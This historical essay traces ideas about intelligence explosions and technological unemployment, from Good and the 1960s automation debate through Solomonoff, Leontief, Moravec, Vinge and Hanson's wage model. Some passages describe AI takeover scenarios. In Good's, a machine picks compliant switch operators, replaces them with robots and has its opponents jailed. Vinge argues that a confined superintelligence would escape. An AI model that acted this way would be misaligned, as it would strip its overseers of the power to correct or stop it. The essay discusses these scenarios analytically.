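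Good made points that could serve as an answer, though he did not present them that way. A machine that was ten times as good as the best engineer and worked a thousand times as fast would do the 10,000 years of work in one year, and he expected components to run about a million times as fast as neurons. Many machines could also share the work. In the 1962 essay he argued that machines could communicate so closely as to act as one, while human committees rely on speech, which is slow. But a thousand machines at $500 million each would cost $500 billion, far more than he thought anyone would spend. Speed is therefore the better answer, provided the work is mostly thinking.

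Whether an explosion occurs also depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose each machine is twice as capable as the one that designed it. If each step is one and a half times as hard as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and progress speeds up. If each step is four times as hard, it takes twice as long, and progress slows down. In the second case, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but there is no explosion. His definition does not rule this out. The elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues use measures this effect. Yudkowsky, in a paper that starts from Good's paragraph, treated the returns from reinvesting intelligence as an open problem.

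Good did consider a ceiling, which would stop progress at some level, possibly after an explosion. Diminishing returns are a different obstacle because they can prevent the explosion even if there is no highest level. The editor's remark about intractable problems comes closer to the problem of diminishing returns than any of the doubts Good listed.

Turning a design into a machine also takes components, electricity, factories and money. In 1965 Good estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain would cost about $100 billion, or ten dollars a neuron, and he wanted the machine's first task to be designing a more economical one. If each new machine were much cheaper than the one before, money would soon stop being the main limit. Good paid less attention to time. Chip factories take time to build, and the medical advances he expected every month would need trials on patients, who would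 not recover faster just because the doctor was more intelligent.

These physical inputs also affect the forecast of unemployment. In the 1962 essay, the explosion produces the robots, so human workers would have to build and supply the early machines. Demand for electricians and factory workers could rise while scientists moved into a secondary role. That demand would fall only when the robots were ready, and a shortage of parts or power would delay them too.

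Finally, the machine has to be willing to design a better one. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused to do so because it "did not wish to be put out of a job". He thought this was no great difficulty, since a selfish machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. This would still allow an intelligence explosion, but it makes the condition about docility harder to meet, because such a machine is by assumption acting in its own interests.

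Good's argument makes an intelligence explosion a serious possibility if people can build the first ultraintelligent machine, but it does not justify the word "unquestionably". Good saw the problems of cost, motive and control, and at least mentioned a ceiling. But he had no estimate of how much one round of improvement would help with the next, so he could not know whether the process would speed up or fade.

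### Operators who do not fear for their jobs

In 1958 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, assuming that people managed to build one within a century. He was more cautious in his 1965 paper than in his earlier forecasts, writing that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser reports that by 1970 Good expected the machine in about 1994, twenty-four years away, give or take ten years. The end of that range, 2004, passed without such a machine.

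In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which did not yet exist. He had become more worried about control. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to think about them. He proposed starting an association to study the matter, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980.

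Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied that the machine could recommend who should operate the switch, suggest high pay for them, and choose older men "who would not be worried about losing their jobs". Later it could replace them with robots, leaving nobody to switch it off. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and if necessary have them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the motivation of machines, as they should with politicians.

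In Good's story, the loss of jobs leads to the loss of control. The operators' work is a safeguard because someone paid to stand at the switch can also use it. Fear of unemployment gives an operator a selfish reason to object to the robots, but a well-paid man close to retirement has much less of one. Turing had worried that experts would use gibberish to protect their positions against the machine, whereas the danger in Good's story is that the operators have little reason to protect theirs.

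The story assumes that a machine has its own aims and can persuade its owners to follow its advice on staffing, and Good did not show that either was likely. But the general point does not depend on either assumption. An organisation that runs on human labour needs enough people willing to do the work, and they can refuse. Each job that goes to a machine removes someone who could have refused, whether or not anyone intended that.

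Good also considered what would follow if people became redundant and eventually extinct. The society of machines might carry on in a complex and interesting way, but if machines could not be conscious, nobody would be there to find it interesting. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero, but thought that societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury had negative value.

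In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

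## The American automation debate, 1955–1966

While Good was speculating about ultraintelligent machines, others were debating machines that American factories and offices could already buy. The consultant John Diebold had given "automation" its modern meaning in a 1952 book, using it to mean redesigning a whole factory around machines that control themselves. By the early 1960s many people blamed automation for unemployment, which had stayed high after the recession of 1958.

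The American Interest describes two camps, the "expansionists," who blamed unemployment on too little total spending, and the "structuralists," who mainly blamed machines. Much of the alarm came from particular workplaces. Akst (2013), in *Automation Anxiety*, recalls a 1963 picture in Life magazine of the Milwaukee-Matic, a machine tool controlled by punched tape, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. If each of the 180 Milwaukee-Matics in American factories had replaced 18 people, they would have eliminated 3,240 jobs in a country with about four million unemployed. Diebold regularly complained that the critics argued from anecdotes.

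### Simon's twenty-year forecast

Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, made the boldest forecast. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". The American Interest dates the sentence to 1956 and other accounts to 1965, but Muehlhauser, who checked the original texts, dates it to 1960. It probably comes from a book of lectures that Simon published that year. A library catalogue entry for the revised edition, *The New Science of Management Decision* (1977), lists a 1965 edition titled *The Shape of Automation*, which would explain the later date.

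The earlier date may come from confusion with a talk that Simon wrote with his colleague Allen Newell and gave in 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes the talk's claim that machines that think, learn and create already existed. Simon predicted in the talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. But he gave no date for when machines would handle the full range of human problems, saying only that it would happen "in a visible future".

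Simon did not expect mass unemployment, partly because of comparative advantage. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) discusses another of Simon's 1960 texts, an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. Simon supposed that computers were a thousand times as fast as bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times as fast as stenographers at taking dictation. Firms would then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers were better at both jobs.

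To illustrate with invented prices, suppose an hour of computer time costs $500, and clerks and stenographers earn $2 an hour. In an hour, the computer does bookkeeping that would cost $2,000 in wages, so the firm automates it. In the same time it does dictation that would cost only $200, so the stenographers keep their jobs. But if computer time falls to $100 an hour, the firm will automate dictation too, unless stenographers accept $1 an hour. Restrepo later derived this cap on pay.

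The software entrepreneur Martin Ford makes a similar objection in *Comparative Advantage v. Machines*. If tractors were scarce, a farmer would use them where they helped most and leave the remaining work to oxen. But the farmer can buy as many tractors as the farm needs, and must do so to compete with other farmers. Jobs are therefore safe under Simon's argument only while machines are scarce or expensive, as computers were in 1960.

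Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in some manual work, in operating equipment such as earth-movers, in some unstructured problem solving and in face-to-face services. He thought engineers would probably match the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade but were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs". The ten-year forecast was far too early, but Langlois judged in 2002 that the essay's predictions about the division of labour had held up remarkably well.

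Simon's other reason was that people would keep finding things to buy. In a review of *The Shape of Automation*, the economist Robert Heilbroner calculated that with growth of 3% a year, the average family's income would reach $112,000 a year by 2045. He thought demand would reach a ceiling before then, unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon (1966) replied that people, with a little warning, could find reasonable ways to spend that much "without vomiting". He also pointed out that after half a century of rapid technological progress, unemployment was below 4% and falling. He concluded that "economic institutions, not technology" determined the level of employment.

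### The Triple Revolution memorandum

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about changes in weapons, human rights and production. The covering letter carried 26 names, and the printed pamphlet listed 35, including Heilbroner. The signatories also included the chemist Linus Pauling, *Scientific American*'s publisher Gerard Piel, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin, the student activist Tom Hayden and a Detroit car worker, James Boggs. The economist Gunnar Myrdal signed but said he was only in "broad agreement".

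"The Triple Revolution" used the word "cybernation" for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. It predicted that cybernation would provide almost unlimited productive capacity while requiring less and less human labour. But most people could buy goods only if they had a job. When machines displaced them, they bought less, so firms produced less and laid off other workers. The country could then have idle factories and poor people at the same time.

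The signers concluded that cybernation was breaking "the traditional link between jobs and incomes". They asked the government to guarantee every person and family an adequate income "as a matter of right", in place of unemployment insurance and welfare payments. They thought the machines could abolish poverty and did not want to stop them.

As evidence, the signers noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. About 30% of Black teenagers were unemployed. They also thought the official count of four million unemployed left out at least four million more people who had given up looking for work.

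For the transition, they proposed training 100,000 more teachers a year, building up to a million low-cost homes a year, and spending at least $2 billion a year on public works. They also wanted the government to use its licensing power to regulate the speed of cybernation. They estimated that $2 billion of public works would create at most 400,000 jobs, a tenth of the number officially unemployed, and said that more public investment was unlikely to produce full employment.

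Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald dissented from this part in a footnote. They expected machines, rather than people, to fill new openings for conventional work. If they were right, creating more work would not be enough to give people jobs, and the economists' standard reply would fail. The footnote gives no evidence that machines could already do this.

The guaranteed income also had opponents on the other side. A 1964 magazine article reprinted in *Own the Machine* (2012) mentions a critic who suspected the middle classes of using the payments to stop the poor from rising. The White House sent a polite reply noting that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change.

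### The commission's explanation

In its 1966 report, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected the idea that the country was on the verge of an economic transformation, writing, "We dissent from this view." According to The American Interest, its members surveyed 36 large industries and found automation spreading much more slowly than the anecdotes suggested. They thought 16 of the industries were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade. They also found that the jump in productivity was less significant than it had looked, and attributed it partly to causes other than technology.

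The commission blamed high unemployment mainly on the government's failure to keep total spending growing fast enough. Suppose output per worker rises by 3% a year and the labour force grows by 1.5%. Total spending, after inflation, must then grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment steady. If it grows by only 3.5%, employment grows by about 0.5%, and unemployment rises by roughly one percentage point a year. If it grows by 5.5%, unemployment falls by about as much. If technology advances faster, spending must grow faster too, but the government can raise spending by cutting taxes or buying more itself.

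In a similar calculation, the memorandum's signers estimated that national output had to rise by $30 billion a year to stop unemployment from rising, and by another $40–60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level. The two groups therefore disagreed less about the arithmetic than about whether anyone could raise demand that fast. The president's Council of Economic Advisers thought this was possible. According to Commentary's *Automation and the State*, the council expected investment and consumer demand to help displaced workers more than anything else would.

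They also disagreed about whether technology was speeding up. Piel and others argued that inventions were reaching the market sooner. Akst puts the average wait at 30 years before the First World War and nine in the early 1960s. An essay in The New York Review of Books objected that such comparisons leave out inventions that have not yet paid off, such as atomic energy, which was barely competitive almost twenty years after people predicted it would be cheap. This is a serious flaw, because a recent invention can enter the average only if it succeeded quickly.

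The commission acknowledged the harm to individuals. Its members called technological change "a major factor in the displacement and temporary unemployment of particular workers", and worried that it might leave the unskilled with no future job opportunities. Autor notes that they recommended a guaranteed minimum income for each family and government jobs for people who could not find other work. They saw these measures as insurance, whereas the memorandum's signers thought a guaranteed income was already necessary.

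### What happened to unemployment

Congress cut taxes in February 1964, and spending on the Vietnam War rose sharply from the second half of 1965. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these average unemployment rates for each year:

| 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 3.5% |

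These figures refute the claim that the machines of the 1960s had made it impossible to raise demand fast enough for full employment. Discouraged workers giving up their job search cannot explain the fall in unemployment, because civilian employment rose from about 66 million in 1961 to 78 million in 1969.

The Vietnam War complicates the comparison. The memorandum's signers had written that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending, and the draft took young men out of the civilian labour market. But unemployment had already fallen by more than two percentage points by 1965, when the wartime build-up was just beginning. Military orders also create jobs by raising demand, which supports the commission's explanation. Daniel Bell, a sociologist on the commission, thought any modern government could achieve full employment without a war if it was willing to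 use its fiscal powers.

Displaced workers can fare badly even when the unemployment rate is low. Akst reports that the share of American men outside the formal labour force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18%. Median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 who had not finished high school fell by 66% after inflation from 1969 to 2009. Akst attributes the lost jobs to some combination of trade and technology, so automation is only part of the cause.

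The 1960s do not show what would happen under full automation, because machines could not yet do most of the work that the extra spending created.

### Why Good's argument stayed outside the debate

Neither the memorandum nor Simon's 1966 letter mentions machines that design machines. Theobald (1964) came closer in an August article, *Cybernation and Human Rights*, which said that manufacturers were building the latest machines "practically to repair themselves". But repair only restores a machine to its earlier condition, while Good's argument requires each machine to design a better one.

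In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said he expected computers to replace people in many "semirote activities". He also asked what people would do if machines became smarter than humans and started to take over, but he thought that problem was a long way off, if it ever came. He did not suggest that either development would lead to the other.

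The two arguments were about different machines. The memorandum's signers meant factory controls and office computers, which could displace workers without being intelligent. Good wrote about a machine that nobody knew how to build, and he mentioned its effects on work only in passing. He wrote mainly for scientists, while the signers wanted to change government policy. They insisted that unemployment was already a problem, so an intelligence explosion that might begin in 1978 would have done little to help their case.

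These differences do not explain the case of Simon, who knew both artificial intelligence and economics. *Post-Industrial Engineering* (Mamo, 2011) traces wider connections between computing research and management theory in these years. Simon's predicted dates were also close to Good's. He expected machines to be capable of any human work by about 1980, which would include research.

Yet in his reply to Heilbroner, Simon expected average incomes to rise from $14,000 in 1986 to $28,000 in 2006, or about 3.5% a year, long after machines would have become able to do everything people did. He treated intelligent machines as another step in ordinary technological progress, whereas Good had expected science to develop explosively at the same stage. Simon's view would make sense if people remained a bottleneck in research or production, but he did not say so in the letter.

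### Why automation scares return

The American Interest links these scares to the business cycle. Writers worried about too much leisure in good times and about machines when unemployment rose. The debate ended almost at once when jobs became plentiful. The pattern does not always hold, though, because alarm returned in the late 2010s, when American unemployment was only about 3.6%.

In *Automation and the Future of Work*, the economic historian Aaron Benanav argues that theories of automation return when economies persistently fail to create enough good jobs. He attributes the shortage in recent decades to slow growth, which he traces to worldwide overcapacity in manufacturing. People mistake the effects of this slow growth, he says, for those of faster technological change.

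In *Labor's End*, the historian Jason Resnikoff argues that employers after the Second World War often used the word "automation" for changes that made people work harder and faster. Talk of machines that would abolish labour made these changes look like progress. His account helps explain why workers could have good reason to fear "automation" even where machines did not replace them.

These explanations help show why people believed the forecasts, but they cannot settle whether a later forecast is right, because a fear of machines that begins in a recession can still turn out to be correct about the next machine. *The Cybernation Revolution*, a recent commentary from Free Systems, concludes that the memorandum's signers were badly wrong and that AI could still be different.

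The memorandum's main claim was that cybernation was already causing lasting unemployment in 1964. This is hard to defend as early rather than wrong, because the unemployment rate was below 4% within two years. The footnote by Theobald and Boggs can reasonably be defended as early, since machines may yet take most new work, and Ford's point about copying machines explains why people might then be unable to compete.

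## From Solomonoff's equations to Vinge's singularity, 1974–1993

After the automation scare ended, a few engineers and computer scientists continued to discuss Good's argument. In 1974, as lukeprog records, Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's sentence about the survival of man, then added that the ultraintelligent machine might instead "render the human race redundant". He doubted that a merely intelligent person could predict what such a machine would do. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, tried to predict when such a machine would arrive.

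### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, divided the history and future of the field into seven milestones:

- A: the Dartmouth summer workshop of 1956, where modern AI research began
- B: a general theory of problem solving, including the kind people call creative
- C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself
- D: a machine that can read almost any English text and make use of what it reads
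- E: a machine with nearly human problem-solving ability in certain fields, presumably mathematics, science and industry
- F: a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community
- G: a machine with many times that capacity

He was least sure about the general theory, which he thought could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, though he considered 2 to 25 much more likely. C and D might follow within five or ten years, E a few years later, and F about ten years after E. Researchers had made little progress on self-improvement by 1985. Newell and Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which did well in several other areas, could not find good rules of thumb for itself.

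The explosion in Solomonoff's paper comes from thousands of copies of the milestone E machine, which join human computer scientists and help them make computing cheaper. It does not depend on one machine rewriting itself.

### The infinity point

In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that how fast it fell depended on the number of computer scientists, so if machines doubled that number, the cost would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more machine scientists, who would make the cost fall faster still.

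He wrote this as two equations. In them, c is the size of the community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start, when all the scientists are human. R is annual spending on machine scientists, as a fraction of what it would cost at starting prices to match the whole human community.

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that the community grows by the amount of money spent times what the money buys. The second means that computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. A is 0.1733, which gives a doubling every four years when c is 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives x in terms of c, and substituting the result into the first leaves a single equation:

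dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Here, once c is large, a community twice as large grows four times as fast, compared with twice as fast in exponential growth. The value of c reaches infinity in a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost about a thousandth as much, or $100 million. If somebody then spent $10 million a year, R would be 0.1, and c would become infinite about 11 years later, in roughly 2036.

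The community would seem to grow slowly for most of those 11 years, taking 5.3 years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold. It would reach a hundred times its original size, Solomonoff's milestone G, only six weeks before the infinity point.

The amount of spending matters surprisingly little. By Solomonoff's calculation, spending ten times as much shortens the wait from about 11 years to 4.6, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to 21.5. The result depends far more on what happens to the cost of computing, as the following calculations with R at 0.1 show:

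| Assumption about computing costs | Size of the community after 10 years | Years until it is 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall faster in proportion to the number of scientists (Solomonoff) | 12 | 11 |
| Costs halve every four years, however many scientists there are | 3.7 | 30 |
| Each halving takes twice as much research as the one before | 3.3 | 36 |
| Costs stop falling | 2 | 990 |

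Only the first assumption produces an infinity. Under the third, machines still help with the research, but its growing difficulty offsets enough of their help to leave ordinary exponential growth. Solomonoff's equations omit this difficulty, as does Good's argument.

Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means that equations have stopped describing the world. He called the continued fall in computing costs the critical part, and noted that it had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". But his model requires costs to fall faster than they had in the past. With a community a hundred times as large, the cost of computing would have to halve every two weeks, which is faster than anyone can rebuild a chip factory.

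In an afterthought, he said his estimate of the hardware needed to match one brain might be three to ten times too low. But he thought he had overestimated the hardware needed to match a community of scientists, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far more fully than scientists can by talking.

### What the cheap machines would do

On Solomonoff's figures, the hardware for one artificial scientist would cost about $10,000 in 2025, when the 11 years begin. He expected artificial intelligence to become cheaper than human intelligence, and noted that training the first machine would be expensive but copying its memory into the next would cost very little. Solomonoff's machine would cost less than a year's pay for most of the people whose work it could do, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine was too expensive to replace clerks. Solomonoff's machine would reach that price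 while nearly all computer scientists were still human, so many people could lose their jobs before the explosion.

Solomonoff did not draw this conclusion, and his discussion of social effects leaves out unemployment. He worried about the pace of invention. A community a hundred times as large might produce a century's discoveries in a year, and he asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, fusion bombs, lasers and computers arriving at once. People had used nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped the machines could explain each new technology, and thought people would be foolish to use one they could not understand. The machines might also predict the results of social policies, although publishing a prediction can change what people do and make it false.

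### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who had won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, took up the question that Solomonoff left out, without assuming that machines would improve themselves. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), based on his testimony to a committee of Congress, uses the example of telephone operators. Handling a million long-distance calls took several thousand operators in the late 1940s, but only a few dozen by 1979. The number of calls per operator kept rising, and would become infinite when the company dismissed the last one. By the same measure, farm horses became more "productive" as tractors replaced them. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that employers still need the workers.

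Leontief thought that people had avoided technological unemployment partly by choosing to work less. The average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but was still 41.8 in 1977. He did not expect investment to create enough jobs to make up the difference. A member of his research team had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and needed fewer than fifty men per shift.

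By 1982, Leontief saw reasons to believe that human labour would not remain the "principal factor of production" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). The next year he developed the comparison with horses in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. He wrote that earlier machines had replaced muscle, so workers moved to jobs that required more thought and their wages rose, but computers were now replacing thought. He argued that any worker who follows specific instructions can in principle be replaced, and that displaced workers were no more certain to find other jobs than displaced horses had been.

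Wage cuts would only delay this. A farmer could have kept horses a little longer by feeding them fewer oats, but tractors kept improving, and a horse has to eat. Suppose a horse's oats cost $3 a day and a tractor does the same work for $2. The horse can still pull a plough, and may be better suited to some jobs than others, but no job the tractor can do for $2 will pay for the horse's oats. The oats in Leontief's comparison stand for what a worker needs to live on, so Restrepo's cap on pay threatens survival once it falls below that amount.

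The standard objection is that people, unlike the horses that tractors replaced, can change occupation. Dollars & Sense's *Will Artificial Intelligence Mean Massive Job Loss?* notes that farm work shrank from 40% to 2% of the American labour force during the twentieth century without causing mass unemployment, because growing industries and services employed people instead. People are also customers, owners and voters, so they can create demand for each other's work and claim part of what machines produce.

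Leontief would reply that the farm workers moved into jobs that needed a human mind, which is what the new machines were beginning to replace. A long record of successful adjustment is also less reassuring than it looks. In a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee note that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. An observer in 1900 could have cited those sixty years as evidence that machines created work for horses, but by 1960 only three million horses were left.

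The objection still holds for any machine that takes over only some tasks, including every machine Leontief could have seen in 1983, but it fails under full automation. The comparison with horses shows what could happen to wages in that case, but is not evidence that full automation is coming.

Leontief thought that machines could not replace creative imagination and that science could not advance without it. This separates him from Good and Solomonoff, since a machine without imagination could not take over the work of designing better machines. This limit on machines would protect few jobs, because he thought only a few outstanding people could earn a living from their imagination.

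He proposed sharing the remaining work through shorter hours, longer holidays and earlier retirement, and topping up wages with public payments. He thought that raising hourly pay to make up for shorter hours would only encourage employers to buy more machines. He joked that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress might have put all 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged the cost to the defence budget.

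### Nilsson's welcome and Moravec's retirement plan

In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (Nilsson, 1984), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson argued that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. He thought people should be enthusiastic about this, since most would probably rather do something other than their present jobs. He gave one economic and one psychological reason why they feared it instead, and ended by discussing the problems of moving to an economy that needed less human work.

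Nilsson's case, like Selfridge's, depends on separating work from income. A household gains from losing a dull job only if it has some other claim on the machines' output. In a letter to the magazine that published the article, available on the AAAI's site, a reader named Jim Kornell wrote that such changes were unlikely without a revolution comparable to the Renaissance. Much later, as an emeritus professor, Nilsson said in *The Future of Work* that his own concern about AI was its effect on employment.

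Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described how the whole transition might go. He set out four generations of robots in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) and developed the economics in *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993). Programs of the time could reason roughly as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000.

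Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match the human retina and ten trillion to match the whole brain. Computing had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, twice the rate Solomonoff assumed. On this basis, Moravec expected robots with the abilities of a reptile in 2000–2010, a mammal in 2010–2020, a primate in 2020–2030 and a human in 2030–2040. He thought the last generation could replace people "in every essential task" and would design its own successors. In a 1995 magazine interview archived by Elon University, he said that by around 2040 there would be no job people could do better than robots.

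Moravec thought that shorter hours, Leontief's remedy, would eventually fail because the working day would have to shrink almost to nothing to keep everyone employed. People might try to live by entertaining each other while robots produced the food and goods. But robots would not pay for entertainment, so money would pile up in the robot industries until, in the extreme case, warehouses were full of goods that nobody could afford. The Triple Revolution memorandum had expressed much the same fear.

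Moravec then corrected this picture, saying that the owners of the robot companies would still receive profits and could spend them on other people's services, much as lords once supported tradesmen. He expected the majority to vote against living like this. They could tax the companies and pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He called the result "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

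The plan relies on people keeping political control of companies far more intelligent than themselves. Moravec wanted to build the law into the companies' software so that they would have no wish to break it. Yet he expected the companies to study their customers' minds and steer customers "like adults redirecting toddlers", and they could presumably steer voters the same way. Even loyal companies could move away from communities that taxed them too heavily. Moravec answered the question of income better than Good had, but his answer depends on solving the problem of control, which Good had left unsolved.

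### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the intelligence explosion its modern name, the singularity. He presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a NASA symposium in March 1993, ten years after writing about the idea in a short column for *Omni* magazine. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

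Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain. The first three routes depended largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

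Vinge credited Good with "the essence of the runaway" and quoted the passage on the ultraintelligent machine in full. To explain why progress would speed up, he argued that people can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than evolution can test them by letting animals live or die. Greater minds might be faster again by a similar factor, and he saw "no reason" why they would not create still greater ones in even less time. This analogy provides less support than Solomonoff's equations, which at least show how strongly each improvement must help the next.

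Vinge went further than Good in describing what would follow. He argued that a superhuman machine would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that locking it up would not work, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would find a way out. He used "singularity" for the point at which people have to discard their old models of the world, so his term refers to unpredictability rather than the infinite quantity in Solomonoff's equation.

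Vinge also did not think governments could prevent the Singularity. He argued that every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that banned one would only ensure that somebody else got it first. On this argument, ordinary automation helps cause the Singularity, because the competition that drives firms to replace workers also brings investment in more capable machines.

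### Unemployment as an early symptom

Vinge expected several symptoms before the Singularity. New ideas would spread faster, science fiction writers would find the near future ever harder to imagine, and automation would take over "higher and higher level jobs". Software for algebra and engineering design already spared skilled people most of their drudgery, and he concluded that truly productive work was becoming limited to an ever smaller elite. In the NASA version he wrote that "we are seeing" the predictions of true technological unemployment finally come true. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version for *Whole Earth Review*, changes this claim about 1993 to a forecast by replacing "we are seeing" with "we will see".

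In Good's 1962 essay, machines first transformed science and then designed the robots that caused unemployment. Vinge's order is the opposite, which is plausible if computers become cheap and useful long before they become superhuman, as they had begun to do by 1993. But a shrinking elite of essential workers does not by itself imply unemployment, since the others may all have jobs entertaining each other, as in Moravec's story, for as long as their customers have money. Vinge's prediction also fits some of his routes to superhuman intelligence better than others, since people who merge with their computers might become more employable.

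Vinge gave no figure for how much unemployment there would be or how long before the Singularity it would appear. The best evidence for his view would be unemployment that spreads to increasingly skilled workers, from clerks to engineers to scientists, and persists while total spending is growing fast enough to employ everyone. Displaced workers would retrain and find machines already doing the new jobs. A rise in unemployment during a recession would not count as evidence, nor would the decline of a single trade.

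If superhuman machines arrived while most people still had jobs, Vinge would be right about the Singularity but wrong that mass unemployment would precede it. High employment is only weak evidence against a coming Singularity, because wages and employment can stay high until machines can do the last human tasks. Mass unemployment would not prove that one was near either, since Leontief expected it from machines that could never do science. Vinge also thought the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, so unemployment could rise beforehand and still give little idea of the date.

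Vinge was more specific about what people would see if the Singularity were not coming. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work it required. This is a better test than the unemployment rate because it bears directly on whether machines can speed up the making of better machines, and Solomonoff's infinity depends on the assumption that they can. Few people design computers, so whether machines took over their work would hardly affect national employment.

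## Hanson's wage model and the dispute with Yudkowsky, 1994–2013

Solomonoff and Vinge started from machines that help to design better machines, whereas the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen to wages and growth if machines merely became cheap enough to do people's jobs. In 1994 he wrote an article about "uploads", computer simulations of particular human brains, which could in principle do any mental work that the original person could. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, told a mailing list that he had done a formal analysis in which growth could easily become ten times faster while wages fell as fast as computer prices.

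### Wages in an economy with machine workers

The full paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adapts a standard growth model:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents are elasticities. Hanson sets α at 0.25, so 1% more labour raises output by 0.25%, and workers in a competitive market receive a quarter of output. He sets β at 0.5, and γ at 0.02 because computers do a small part of the economy's work. He then adds machines that can do whatever people do and counts them as part of L.

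Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years. Nothing that happens in the model changes these rates.

In Hanson's model, nobody builds machine workers as long as they cost more than human ones. Output grows by 4.3% a year, doubling every 16 years, and wages grow by about 2.8% a year. Roughly half of that wage growth comes from cheaper computers, which at first complement labour because people produce more when they have more computing power.

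Once machine workers cost no more than people, investors build as many as they can profitably use. To break even, an owner has to cover the interest on the machine's price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. Both amounts are proportional to the price, so they halve with it every two years if interest rates stay constant. A person doing the same work can't charge more than the machine's owner does. Restrepo found the same limit on wages much later.

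Suppose a worker earns $100 a day, and a machine that could do the job would cost $1,600 a day. Hanson's rates then give:

| Year | Daily cost of the machine | Wage if no such machine existed | Wage the worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,600 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $800 | $106 | $106 |
| 4 | $400 | $112 | $112 |
| 6 | $200 | $118 | $118 |
| 8 | $100 | $125 | $100 |
| 10 | $50 | $132 | $50 |
| 12 | $25 | $140 | $25 |

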